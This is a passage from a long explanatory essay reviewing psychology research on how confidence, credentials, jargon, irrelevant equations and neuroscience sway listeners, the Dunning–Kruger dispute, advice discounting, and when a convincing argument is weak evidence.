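In the second experiment, 82 students worked in pairs to decide which of two simple shapes was closer in size to a target, and one partner's target made this much easier. Pairs agreed on the better-informed partner's answer in 86% of trials and on the other answer in 8%. Some of this agreement was luck rather than persuasion, because a student who guesses between two options will often pick the same one as their partner. If both partners had chosen alone, with the accuracy people showed in the pilot study, they would have agreed on the right shape in about 48% of trials (0.905 × 0.53) and disagreed in another 48%. Pairs settled most of those disagreements by talking, and chose the right answer about ten times as often as the wrong one.

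Pulford and colleagues varied the students' evidence, not their confidence, and asked how confident they were only after the discussion. So the better-informed partner might have persuaded the other by giving better reasons. That is plausible for the faces, since students compared ears and hairstyles in detail, but much less plausible for the shapes, where a whole conversation could consist of one student suggesting an answer and the other repeating it.

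In the pilot study for the faces, people who knew more were more confident, but those who knew almost nothing were still far too sure of themselves. People with a good likeness were right 73% of the time and about 63% confident on average, while people with a poor likeness were right 7% of the time and about 37% confident. Outside the laboratory, how well confidence indicates accuracy depends on the circumstances. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that eyewitnesses who are highly confident when they first identify a suspect are surprisingly accurate if the police have tested them properly. After an unfair line-up, even a highly confident identification is much less reliable.

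Speed of answering worked much like confidence. In the third experiment, 78 students did the shapes task either face to face or by instant message. The better-informed partner suggested an answer first in 73% of trials, so a quick answer was usually a sign of knowledge. Students who suggested an answer first more often also persuaded their partners more often, and the correlation was about as strong when their evidence was poor (0.43) as when it was good (0.40). Speaking first without proposing an answer was not reliably correlated with persuasion. Among students with poor evidence, the more dominant ones persuaded their partners more, so a forceful person could sometimes prevail despite knowing little. The medium made no detectable difference, so the heuristic works in writing, without a firm voice or upright posture. This matters for AI systems that word their answers confidently.

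Listeners also vary in how sure they are of themselves. Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026), in *Own and others’ confidence in social information use*, studied people's own confidence together with the confidence of others in two experiments with 203 and 213 Americans. In the first, participants saw a picture of 50 to 100 animals for six seconds, estimated the number and rated their confidence. They then saw another participant's estimate and confidence, and could revise their own answer. In the second, run in the week before the 2020 presidential election, participants did the same with predictions of the vote in individual states.

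Participants gave a peer's estimate an average weight of 0.37 in the first experiment and 0.30 in the second. When participants were unsure of themselves, the peer's confidence added 0.12 to that weight in the first experiment and 0.08 in the second, compared with only 0.05 in both when they were sure. Even unsure participants facing a confident peer gave the peer's estimate an average weight of no more than 0.50, and participants copied an estimate outright in fewer than one round in ten.

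These effects are far smaller than those in Pulford and colleagues' experiments, probably in large part because of how participants were paid. Pulford's students earned nothing if they disagreed, whereas Gradassi and colleagues paid people only for their own accuracy. The second arrangement is closer to Daniel's position, and its results suggest that a confident stranger typically shifts people's estimates without replacing them. Neither experiment measured ability, so people who were unsure were not necessarily less able. An able person may well be unsure about the number of animals in a picture.

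### After a mistake

Participants in those experiments did not learn who had been right until the end, if at all. Listeners judge confidence differently once they find out. In a 2007 study of witnesses to a car accident, people at first believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they themselves were doing earlier that day, people found the hesitant witness more credible, according to the British Psychological Society. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) attributes this to calibration, because the confident witness's error showed that her confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people rely on confidence because they assume it is a valid cue when they have no other information. When people see evidence of how well a person's confidence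 matches her accuracy, they rely on that instead.

Listeners can sometimes recognize overconfidence without catching a mistake, by considering whether the speaker could have been so sure in the circumstances. A thesis by Lebensfeld describes evidence that learning of poor viewing conditions reduces people's belief in a highly confident witness more than in a moderately confident one.

But confident people sometimes keep their standing after a failure, and Tenney, Meikle and colleagues investigated why in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019). They asked 444 people to choose a partner for guessing emotions from photographs of faces. One candidate was confident and the other cautious. Some participants read the candidates' statements about how well they had done in a practice round. Others watched videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds, the confident one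 sprawling across his chair and speaking firmly, the cautious one hunched and quiet. Participants rated each candidate's desirability as a partner from 1 to 6, before and after learning that both had scored below average.

| Candidate | Before the scores | After the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Confident in words | 4.39 | 2.80 |
| Cautious in words | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Confident in manner | 4.12 | 2.82 |
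| Cautious in manner | 3.07 | 2.45 |

At first, 68% chose the candidate who was confident in words and 69% chose the one who was confident in manner. After participants saw the scores, support for the verbally confident candidate fell to 40%, while support for the one with the confident manner barely changed, at 67%. The results were similar with female candidates and when participants met the candidates in person.

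Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. A score can refute a man's written claim that he did excellently, but sprawling across a chair doesn't make a claim that can be refuted. They tested this by showing everyone the same silent performances on a tablet computer and changing only the description of what the candidates were doing. When participants believed they were watching the emotion test itself, the share choosing the confident candidate fell from 83% to 47% after the poor scores. When they believed the candidates were rating products, it fell only from 77% to 63%.

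The table also suggests a second explanation, that participants may have been rewarding an accurate forecast at least as much as they were punishing a boast. Both confident candidates lost a lot of ground, 1.59 points for the one who expressed confidence in words and 1.30 for the one who didn't. The two cautious candidates differed more from each other. The one who had predicted a below-average score lost nothing when that score arrived, while the one who had only looked timid lost 0.62.

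Noticing calibration takes some mental effort. *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* (Birch, Severson and Baimel, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which two witnesses named different culprits for hitting a ball through a window. One was sure the ball was red and the other thought it might have been blue, but it was white. On learning this, adults switched to believing the witness who had been unsure about the colour. Children aged five and six kept believing the witness who had been sure of everything, as did adults doing a demanding mental task at the same time.

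### When the signs are worth following

All these signs are informative only while they are hard to fake or somebody checks them against results. A degree takes years of study and a series of exams, so it usually indicates some knowledge, but it takes only one sentence to introduce an actor as Dr Fox. Long words reflect reading and ability in students who already know them, but anyone else can find them in a thesaurus. Being first with an answer takes no effort. Confidence was a good guide in Pulford and colleagues' experiments because people who bluffed lost money. Confidence can also be a fair guide among strangers if they state it in words that others can remember and compare with what happened.

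Daniel's adviser made such a claim when he told Daniel that his investment was back where it began. Daniel could not do the arithmetic, but he could check his next fund statement, which would show £7,500. If he never checks, the adviser loses nothing by sounding sure.

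## Does seeming intelligent count for more with people who cannot judge the argument?

Intuitively, sounding clever should help an adviser more with Daniel, who could not check the arithmetic, than with Ruth, who could. Around 1980, psychologists developed two theories that predict roughly this. In both, b3, the interaction between ability and apparent intelligence, is negative, but only under certain conditions.

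### Two ways of changing one's mind

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people think the arguments through, which Petty and Cacioppo call "elaboration", and change their minds if the arguments hold up. On the peripheral route, people don't think the arguments through but may still change their minds because of a cue such as the speaker's expertise. People take the central route when they have both the motivation and the ability to weigh the arguments, so a cue should lose influence as either rises. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) summarises research which found that changes made by the central route also tend to last longer. That fits Hovland and Weiss's experiment with the physicist and *Pravda*, in which the trusted source's advantage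 had disappeared after four weeks.

Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model similarly distinguishes systematic processing, which means examining the arguments, from heuristic processing, which means applying a simple rule such as "experts are usually right" or the confidence heuristic. In Chaiken's model, a listener can do both at once, so someone who has worked through an argument and found it inconclusive may still be persuaded by the speaker's expertise. Her model therefore also predicts a negative b3, but it allows expertise more influence on able people.

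In both models, "ability" means whether listeners can evaluate a particular message when they encounter it. That depends partly on intelligence, but also on domain knowledge, available time, and the difficulty of the message. The size of b3 should therefore depend on the message. As a hypothetical example, suppose sounding expert wins a speaker 20 extra points among listeners who can't judge the argument and 5 among those who can.

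| Message | Gain with lower-ability listeners | Gain with higher-ability listeners | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups can judge it | 5 points | 5 points | 0 |
| Only the higher group can judge it | 20 points | 5 points | −15 |
| Neither group can judge it | 20 points | 20 points | 0 |

The answer to the title question is yes only in the middle row. The savings fund example belongs there if Ruth is simply the better reasoner. A dispute between two tax lawyers might belong in the bottom row, where neither Ruth nor Daniel can follow the argument and both have equal reason to rely on the lawyers' credentials. The prediction also assumes that listeners have no settled opinion, since someone who already distrusts investment funds doesn't need to judge by how intelligent the speaker seems.

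### Listeners with little at stake

The classic experiments manipulated motivation because it is easier to manipulate than ability. In one, Chaiken gave people either five arguments from an unlikable communicator or one argument from a likable one. People with little at stake changed their opinions significantly more in response to the likable communicator's single argument, while people with more at stake changed theirs slightly more in response to the five arguments. Petty and colleagues criticized this kind of design because people can notice that there are a lot of arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number of arguments may itself be a cue.

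They therefore kept the number of arguments at eight and varied their quality. At the University of Missouri, 145 students listened to a recording in favour of making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject. Some heard strong arguments, such as data showing that scores had recovered at universities with the exam. Others heard weak ones, such as the claim that a friend of the author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The researchers attributed the recording either to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school, but used the same voice for both. They also told half the students that the exam might start the next year, when it would affect them, and the other half that it might start in ten years.

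The table gives average agreement in standardised units. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| Stake and arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source | Gain from expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| High stake, strong arguments | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| High stake, weak arguments | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.20 |
| Low stake, strong arguments | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.52 |
| Low stake, weak arguments | 0.25 | −0.64 | 0.89 |

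Expertise added about 0.7 on average when students had little at stake and about 0.1 when they had a lot. Argument quality added about 0.3 when they had little at stake and about 1.1 when they had a lot. The model predicts this pattern, though the experiment varied motivation rather than ability. The interaction between stake and expertise was barely significant (F = 3.92, p just under 0.05), so this experiment is weak evidence on its own.

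The students' ratings of the speaker complicate the distinction between arguments and cues. Attributing the recording to the commission raised the speaker's perceived qualifications from 5.7 to 6.8 on an 11-point scale. Strong arguments raised them from 4.9 to 7.6, more than twice as much. People who can judge an argument evidently use it to judge the speaker as well, so an experimenter who changes only the stated source leaves out much of what makes someone seem expert.

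The low-stake students could presumably have told the strong arguments from the weak ones if they had cared to. Daniel cares about his £10,000 but can't check the answer. Applying the students' results to him assumes that being unable to judge an argument has the same effect as not bothering to.

### Jurors and difficult testimony

Jurors' situation is closer to Daniel's, because they usually want to get the answer right and may be unable to follow the evidence. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 adults from the Princeton area an hour-long video of a civil trial. The plaintiff said that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. His expert witness either had degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles on cancer, or had studied at obscure colleges and published much less. The expert also testified in either plain language,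 saying that PCBs caused liver disease, or technical language, speaking of "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged the two versions to contain the same information. The defence's expert was always highly qualified and hard to follow.

| Testimony of the plaintiff's expert | Impressive credentials | Modest credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: verdicts for the plaintiff | 91% | 64% |
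| Technical: estimated chance that PCBs caused the illness | 96% | 49% |
| Plain: verdicts for the plaintiff | 64% | 83% |
| Plain: estimated chance that PCBs caused the illness | 53% | 70% |

When the testimony was technical, better credentials nearly doubled the jurors' estimate of the chance that PCBs were to blame. When the testimony was plain, the less distinguished expert was somewhat more persuasive, though that difference could be due to chance. Cooper and colleagues speculate that jurors expected a distinguished scientist to be hard to follow and disliked it when that expectation was wrong.

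The distinguished expert also persuaded jurors more when he used difficult jargon (96%) than when he spoke clearly (53%). Oppenheimer's readers rated writers lower for needlessly long words, but those writers were students and unnamed academics. Perhaps people forgive or even admire difficult language in someone whose credentials suggest that he needs it.

Each group had only 12 to 16 jurors. The 91% is 11 people out of 12, and the 64% below modest credentials is about 10 out of 16, so the verdicts would look quite different if two or three people had changed their minds. The probability estimates are more informative. It is also unclear whether the technical language stopped the jurors from understanding the testimony. They averaged 7.3 out of 10 on a true-or-false quiz about the trial, and those who had heard the technical version did no worse than the others. The quiz neither refutes nor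 supports the explanation, because a juror can remember that a scientist found tumours in rats without being able to tell whether this proves anything about a factory worker.

Cooper and colleagues varied the difficulty of the message and did not measure anyone's ability. But difficulty depends on the listener. Testimony that baffles a shop assistant may be routine to a biochemist, and among jurors with the same background, the more able should be able to follow more of it. If credentials matter more when the testimony is too hard for the juror, they should on average matter more to less able jurors. This inference is reasonable, but only for testimony of middling difficulty. Intelligence may not be enough to judge expert evidence in court. Lawyers are generally intelligent, but few of them know any toxicology, and according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear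 in Court*, judges and attorneys evaluate expert evidence poorly too.

### Meaningless equations

The mathematician Kimmo Eriksson moved into social science and suspected that his new colleagues were too easily impressed by mathematics. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 Americans with postgraduate degrees and varying domain knowledge to rate the research described in two real abstracts on a scale from 0 to 100. One was about food-sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job applications. He chose one of the two at random and added a sentence with an equation. The sentence came from an unrelated paper and announced a mathematical model of "sequential effects", which had nothing to do with either abstract.

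The added sentence raised ratings by 4.7 points on average. It raised them by 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences, and by 13.9 points among people with other degrees, such as education. It made no detectable difference among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology (−1.3 points). The effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research papers as among those who had read 10 to 100.

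Everyone in the experiment had a postgraduate degree, so the groups probably differed less in general ability than groups drawn from the public would. That makes it more plausible that knowledge of mathematics produced the difference in their judgments. But people choose their degrees, and those who chose mathematics may already have been better at quantitative reasoning. Eriksson notes that he did not test the mechanism. Readers could also catch the trick without any mathematics, by noticing that nothing else in the abstract mentioned sequential effects. Some may have seen the symbols and stopped reading closely.

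### Irrelevant brain scans

A larger body of work uses neuroscience in the same way. It began in 2008 with an experiment by Deena Weisberg and colleagues on explanations of psychological findings. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. A bad one just restated the finding by attributing it to people making more mistakes when judging what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans had linked the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobes, which does not explain why the effect occurs.

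Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students taking a neuroscience class, but not to 48 experts, who liked good explanations less when it was added. The design was flawed because the extra text made the explanations longer and, since it came in the middle, may have hidden that the bad ones were circular.

Later experiments fixed these faults and still found the effect. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 people, which found a mild but highly reliable effect on laypeople. Their own preregistered online experiment is the best evidence on who is susceptible. They had 430 people rate explanations from −3 to +3 and sorted them into six levels of expertise, from no high school diploma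 to academic staff in neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly at the lower levels, and the interaction with expertise was strong (p < 0.001). Their model's coefficients imply that the benefit disappears somewhere between a degree in natural science and a doctorate in neuroscience, and that above that point irrelevant neuroscience lowers ratings.

b3 is clearly negative here, but the bottom three levels of "ability" (no diploma, a diploma, a general degree) differ in education, which is correlated with intelligence, while the top levels differ mainly in knowledge of neuroscience. Väth and colleagues fitted a single straight line through all six levels, so their result can't distinguish general ability from domain knowledge as the cause. If the effect fell steadily from the first level to the third, general ability might well be involved. If it stayed flat and then dropped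 among the neuroscientists, domain knowledge would be the likelier cause.

This well-known effect is also inconsistent. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen rated one of the explanations in class. On a scale from −2 to +2, they rated the good explanation 0.83 on average, but 0.28 when it included irrelevant neuroscience. The results varied a lot from year to year, and a clear preference for the version without neuroscience emerged only after about 400 ratings.

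### A test with reasoning scores

Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, came closer to measuring general ability. In four experiments with 385 students, they put the irrelevant sentence at the end of the explanation, where it could not disguise anything. They also gave the students a cognitive reflection test of the bat-and-ball type and two sets of syllogisms, one with familiar content and one with made-up words. For each syllogism, students judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises, regardless of whether it was true. Solving syllogisms about invented animals is a fair example of reasoning about something unfamiliar, though the tests are not an intelligence scale.

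In the first experiment, the irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings by 0.88 on a seven-point scale, while giving a real explanation instead of a circular one raised them by only 0.70. Adding a picture of a brain made no further difference, and *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* lists four studies in which irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings without pictures.

Students who reasoned better were no less susceptible to the neuroscience text. Across the four experiments, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues calculated 21 correlations between a reasoning score and the text's pull. One (−0.24) was statistically significant in the protective direction, about as many as chance alone would produce. In three of the experiments, students who did better on at least one reasoning test were also better at telling good explanations from circular ones. Under the two models, this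 ability should have made them less susceptible to the text.

Each experiment had only 90 to 108 university students, too few to detect a weak correlation reliably. University students also vary less in ability than the general population, which makes correlations smaller. In the first three experiments, the average syllogism score was over 6 out of 8, which left little room to separate good reasoners from very good ones.

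Irrelevant neuroscience may not work by making the writer seem clever. If it did, other prestigious sciences should work as well. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tried irrelevant sentences about genetics, physics and mathematics. Readers rated these sentences, when shown by themselves, at least as highly as the neuroscience. When added to explanations, they raised ratings by 0.20 in one experiment and lowered them by 0.07 in the next, compared with sentences from social science. Neuroscience beat them both times. The researchers conclude that people are swayed less by awe of neuroscience than by a belief that the brain is the right place to look for an explanation of the mind. That would be a mistake about what is relevant, which learning a lot of neuroscience can correct but skill at syllogisms doesn't. This would explain why the experts in other studies resisted and the good reasoners in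 this one didn't. A single course doesn't seem to be enough, since students in an upper-level class on physiological psychology were as susceptible as beginners.

On this reading, the experiments show that reasoning ability did not protect people from one kind of irrelevant information, but they provide less evidence about how people respond to an adviser who merely sounds intelligent.

### The replication dispute

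The experiments on jurors, equations and brain scans are convincing partly because they fit the elaboration likelihood model, so it matters whether the model's central findings hold up. In one of them, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983) reported that people high in need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, were more affected by whether an argument was strong or weak. The interaction was large (partial eta squared = 0.17).

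In the Many Labs 3 project, Ebersole (2016) and collaborators repeated the experiment with 2,365 participants at 20 sites. Strong arguments again persuaded people more than weak ones, but need for cognition made no significant difference to this effect (p = 0.72), and no site found a significant interaction. Petty and Cacioppo replied that the replication had departed from the conditions in which the effect should appear. Among other things, the team had saved time by measuring need for cognition with six questions instead of the usual 18 or 34. A less precise measure weakens any interaction that depends on it, though with so many participants, some trace of a large effect should still appear.

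In 2017, Luttrell, Petty and Xu compared their revised procedure directly with the Many Labs one. The revised procedure produced the original pattern, but the Many Labs one did not. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*. The interaction appeared with the revised procedure (p < 0.001) but was far smaller, explaining about 2.4% of the variance left over after other factors, compared with 17% in 1983. They also could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the Many Labs one (p = 0.135).

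The effect seems to be real, but perhaps a seventh of the size originally reported. The dispute was about motivation and argument quality, so it doesn't settle what happens with ability and expertise. But the experiments on expertise date from the same period and used similarly small samples, so their effects could shrink just as much if the experiments were repeated.

### Could any result count against the models?

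Critics complain that the elaboration likelihood model can be made to fit almost any result. Petty and colleagues themselves wrote that one variable may have "different (and even opposite)" effects, depending on how much the message matters to the listener. In their example, rhetorical questions made people with little at stake think harder about a message but distracted people who were already thinking about it. Expertise, too, can be a shortcut for a listener who isn't thinking and a good reason for one who is, since a specialist's opinion is evidence. If an experiment found that expertise swayed able people more than others, a defender of the model could say that they had thought about it and rightly taken it into account.

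These researchers also define a strong argument in a somewhat circular way. They chose arguments that had prompted mostly favourable thoughts in an earlier test, so it is not surprising that people like those arguments when they think about them.

The defence is that the model does make risky predictions if researchers measure thinking separately. The Missouri experiment measured it by sensitivity to argument quality, because only someone who considers the arguments will care whether they are good. The model then predicts that as ability rises, argument quality should matter more and expertise should matter less. A study would count against the model if it found that more able people were better at separating strong from weak arguments but were just as swayed by an irrelevant credential as less able people. The results of Fernandez-Duque and colleagues look rather like this, except that their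 cue was probably not a credential.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of the title question would measure people's intelligence and then vary how expert the source seemed. No such experiment has turned up, though one may exist. Rhodes and Wood's review pooled studies of ability without coding the source, and the experiments on expertise varied how much the listener had at stake, how difficult the message was, or how much training the reader had. The evidence for a negative b3 is good for domain knowledge and fair for motivation and message difficulty. A negative b3 for general intelligence is an extrapolation, and the study that came closest to testing it found no effect.

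The experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers would recruit people across the range of ability, give them separate tests of fluid intelligence and knowledge of the subject, and have them answer questions before and after hearing an adviser. They would independently vary how intelligent the adviser seems and how good his arguments are, and include some questions that only the more able participants could check. Without those questions, they would be testing the top or bottom row of the table of predictions, where b3 should be zero even if both theories are right.

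The main obstacle to answering this question is the number of people a study needs. In the invented figures from Case A, a clever-sounding speaker gained 20 points with low-ability listeners and 10 with high-ability ones. With one decision per person, researchers would need about 700 people in each of the four groups, or 2,800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those gains at the usual significance threshold. Cooper and colleagues had 54 jurors, who each gave one verdict. Asking each person many questions would reduce the number of people needed.

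## Can people tell who knows more than they do, and when should they defer?

Judging the speaker instead of the argument works only if listeners can tell which speakers know more than they do. *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most people can judge general intelligence to some extent, even after a very short encounter. The article describes a German study by Christoph Heine and colleagues that examined who judges it best.

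In the study, 198 judges, most of them university students, watched 50 one-minute videos of people whose intelligence the researchers had already tested. The people in the videos did things like read a weather report aloud, explain the word "symmetry" or describe something they had recently enjoyed. The judges rated each person's intelligence on a five-point scale and took three ability tests themselves.

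Judges were more accurate if they were more intelligent, better at reading emotions or more satisfied with their lives. Empathy, openness and gender made no difference. Good judges relied heavily on how clearly people articulated their words and on what they said, including their vocabulary. Articulate speech was a valid sign here, though Dr Fox showed that an actor can fake it. Many of the judges were psychology students, who may have known what to look for.

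If this result holds more widely, less intelligent listeners are worse at telling clever speakers from others, but they don't necessarily defer more to speakers who seem clever. Heine and colleagues measured how accurate people's impressions are, whereas b3 concerns how much an impression influences people of different ability. Daniel could give his impressions as much weight as Ruth gives hers and still follow the wrong adviser more often. Judges can also rank strangers fairly well by spotting the least able ones, even if they can't recognise anyone cleverer than themselves.

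### The flawed evaluator

In *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (2011), the psychologist David Dunning argues that people are bad at recognising superior ability, because producing a right answer and recognising one often take the same knowledge. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it, and won't notice when someone else gets it right. Dunning calls this a double burden.

In a 1999 experiment by Justin Kruger and Dunning, students who had done badly on a grammar test also graded other students' tests less accurately. Seeing better work didn't help them judge their own. Before looking at the other tests, students in the bottom quarter thought on average that they had outperformed 60.5% of their peers, and afterwards they thought 65.4%. Students in the top quarter raised their estimates from 69.5% to 79.7%, because they saw that others had found the test harder than they had.

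Dunning later worked with Jeremy Cone on the failure to spot top performers, which he thinks affects everyone. In SmartPlanet's *Q&A*, he describes showing people other students' answers to a 20-question reasoning test and asking how many each student had got right. People correctly identified a student with 4 right answers. But they thought a student with a perfect score had only 12 or 13 right, and offering them up to $50 for a correct estimate didn't help. Dunning thinks this happens because people assume answers that differ from their own are wrong.

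A simple example shows that this explanation can reproduce both of Dunning's results. Suppose a judge gets 12 of 20 five-option questions right and marks other people by comparing their answers with his own. He gives the perfect scorer only 12, because their answers match only on the questions he got right. The weak student's true score is 4. If errors are spread evenly, the judge and the weak student will both be right on about 2.4 questions and will choose the same wrong option on about 1.6, so the judge will correctly give the student 4. A judge who got 18 right would give the perfect scorer 18, so abler judges would be better at recognising excellence.

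The problem may also affect groups. Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, warns that pooling opinions can mislead an organisation when too few of its members can identify the best idea. Live Science's *People Aren't Smart Enough for Democracy to Flourish, Scientists Say* describes an election simulated by the sociologist Mato Nagel, in which voters could not recognise when a candidate would be a better leader than they would. Candidates only slightly better than average always won. That result depends on voters being completely unable to recognise skill greater than their own. Dunning's evidence does not go that far, since his participants underrated the perfect scorer but still put her far above the weakest student.

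Dunning thinks people's blind spots are mostly specific to a subject and largely independent of general intelligence, so his results are mainly about domain knowledge. He also names an exception that matters for Daniel. Anyone who can see can judge a basketball free throw by whether the ball went in. So people who can't judge how an expert works can sometimes judge the result.

### The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect

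The idea of the flawed evaluator extends the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who perform worst overestimate their own performance most. In one study of 141 students who had just taken an exam, the bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves near the 60th. Critics argue that this pattern is largely a statistical artefact.

An article in Scientific American describes a demonstration with 1,154 fictional people, whose test scores and self-assessments were both random numbers. On average, the bottom quarter outperformed 12.5% of the others but rated themselves at 50%, so random numbers alone produced an overestimate of 37.5 points. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) point out in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* that someone with the lowest possible score can't underestimate it, so any error must be an overestimate.

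Dunning replies that calling the pattern a regression effect only relabels it, because critics still have to explain why people's estimates are so loosely related to their scores. He has a point, since people whose self-assessments were random would know nothing about their own ability. But that would be equally true of the top quarter, so the pattern alone can't show that unskilled people have a special blind spot. When Dunning and his colleagues corrected for luck in the test scores, the result barely changed. Offering students $100 for estimating their score exactly made no difference either, so they probably weren't just boasting.

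Burson, Larrick and Klayman proposed in 2006 that everyone is poor at judging how they compare with others, and that the difficulty of the task raises or lowers everyone's guesses together. The worst performers would then be furthest off on easy tasks, where everyone guesses high, and the best performers would be furthest off on hard tasks, where everyone guesses low. Their experiments largely supported this. Dunning objects that the experiments mostly used trivia questions, on which people often know that they don't know the answer. He adds that poor performers also overestimate their raw scores, which involve no comparison with others.

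*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) is the most careful test of the Dunning–Kruger effect. It measured the reasoning skill of 151 students and graduates on 48 visual puzzles, then gave them 90 more and asked how confident they were in each answer. Using separate puzzles meant that a lucky or unlucky first score couldn't create the effect. Poor performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but only because they had less information to go on, and they used that information as well as good performers used theirs. They were also less confident than good performers. The usual Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared, but nearly all of it came from differences in performance rather than self-insight.

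In a 2025 talk, published in *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), Dunning said that critics tend to overlook established methods of correcting for statistical noise. He cited a new study of chess players, who believed on average that their official ratings understated their ability by up to 180 points. A player who was 180 points stronger than an opponent would expect to score about 74% in games between them. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* calls research on tournament players perhaps the strongest evidence yet for the effect, because they get precise and continuous feedback. The chess results are good evidence of overconfidence, but they don't show that a lack of skill causes it. McIntosh and colleagues tested that claim using a design that corrected for the noise, and rejected it.

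Most of this dispute concerns how people judge themselves. When students grade someone else's grammar, their own scores aren't used to calculate their errors, so the main objection doesn't apply. The results for the student with a perfect score are less clear, because nobody can overestimate 20 out of 20, so random error alone would lower the average estimate. But random error should also have made people overrate the student with 4 right answers, and it didn't. The evidence that unskilled people are worse at judging other people's answers therefore looks sounder than the better-known claim that they are uniquely bad at judging themselves.

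### Too little deference

The invented judge treated every disagreement as the other person's mistake. People make a milder version of this error when they take advice, giving their own opinion more weight than an equally good one from someone else. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. In the first study in *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, people moved 24% of the way towards the advice. They moved further when they were less confident in themselves or trusted the adviser more.

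*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists two proposed causes. People may cling to their first estimate just because it came first, and they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. Bailey and colleagues discuss a third cause, that people fear bad advice more than they value good advice and so may treat an average adviser much like a poor one.

The moving-dots experiments by Zonca and colleagues, with 89 participants, show how much worse this makes people's final answers. The researchers built a model that calculated the best possible final answer on each trial, given both estimates, both confidence ratings and what the participant could have learned about the adviser so far. In the second experiment, they also told participants in advance how accurate and confident each adviser was, and how closely its confidence tracked its accuracy. They gave participants the same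 information about themselves.

The table shows how far participants' final accuracy fell short of the model's, in percentage points.

| Adviser | Participants learned from results | Participants also told in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points more accurate than the participant | 12 | 10 |
| Confidence closely tracked accuracy | 8 | 6 |
| Same abilities as the participant | 4 | 4 |
| 20 points less accurate than the participant | no detectable gap | no detectable gap |

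When their advisers were most accurate, participants fell furthest short of the accuracy they could have reached. In the first experiment, someone who combined their own opinion and the adviser's well would have beaten even the most accurate adviser by about 6 points.

Failure to recognise the better adviser explains only part of this. Participants in the first experiment rated that adviser about 10 points more accurate than themselves, half the true gap, but still gave its opinion less weight than their own. Telling people about the advisers in advance did not detectably improve how well they weighed advice overall. They also paid too little attention to how confident the adviser was on a particular trial, while using their own confidence almost as much as they should have.

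The third of participants who used advice best gained 13 points of accuracy from it on average. The third who used it worst gained between 0 and 2 points from most advisers and lost 4 points with the least accurate adviser. People whose confidence more closely matched their accuracy used advice better, even after the researchers accounted for their skill at the task.

Overconfident participants gave advice slightly less weight, and they also tended to be less accurate. This doesn't establish that the people who most need advice take the least of it, because Zonca and colleagues calculated overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence, so less accurate people automatically tend to look more overconfident. The same problem affects the Dunning–Kruger effect. The experiments show that too little deference is common, at least when the advice is a bare estimate, but they don't show whether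 it is more common among less intelligent people, partly because judging dots isn't an intelligence test.

### When a convincing argument is weak evidence

Advisers usually give reasons too, and this raises a different question. If Daniel hears an argument that he can't fault, should he believe it?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in a 2013 essay, "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", that he often shouldn't believe an argument just because he finds it convincing. Unorthodox histories of the ancient world convinced him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that in this field, finding an argument convincing was no guide to whether it was true, so he went back to believing the mainstream historians. Alexander thinks many laypeople who refuse to be moved by clever arguments are being sensible rather than closed-minded, because they have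 learned that someone cleverer can talk them into anything.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows when this is right. Suppose an adviser makes a surprising claim about pensions, and 10% of such claims are true. An expert and a novice each find 80% of the arguments for true claims convincing, but the expert is convinced by only 20% of the arguments for false claims, while the novice is convinced by 75%.

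Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and 900 are false. The expert is convinced by 80 of the true ones and 180 of the false ones, so when she is convinced, the chance that the claim is true is 80 / 260, or about 31%. The novice is convinced by 80 true ones and 675 false ones, so the chance for the novice is 80 / 755, or about 11%.

| Listener | Before the argument | If convinced | If not convinced |
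|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10% | 31% | 3% |
| Novice | 10% | 11% | 8% |

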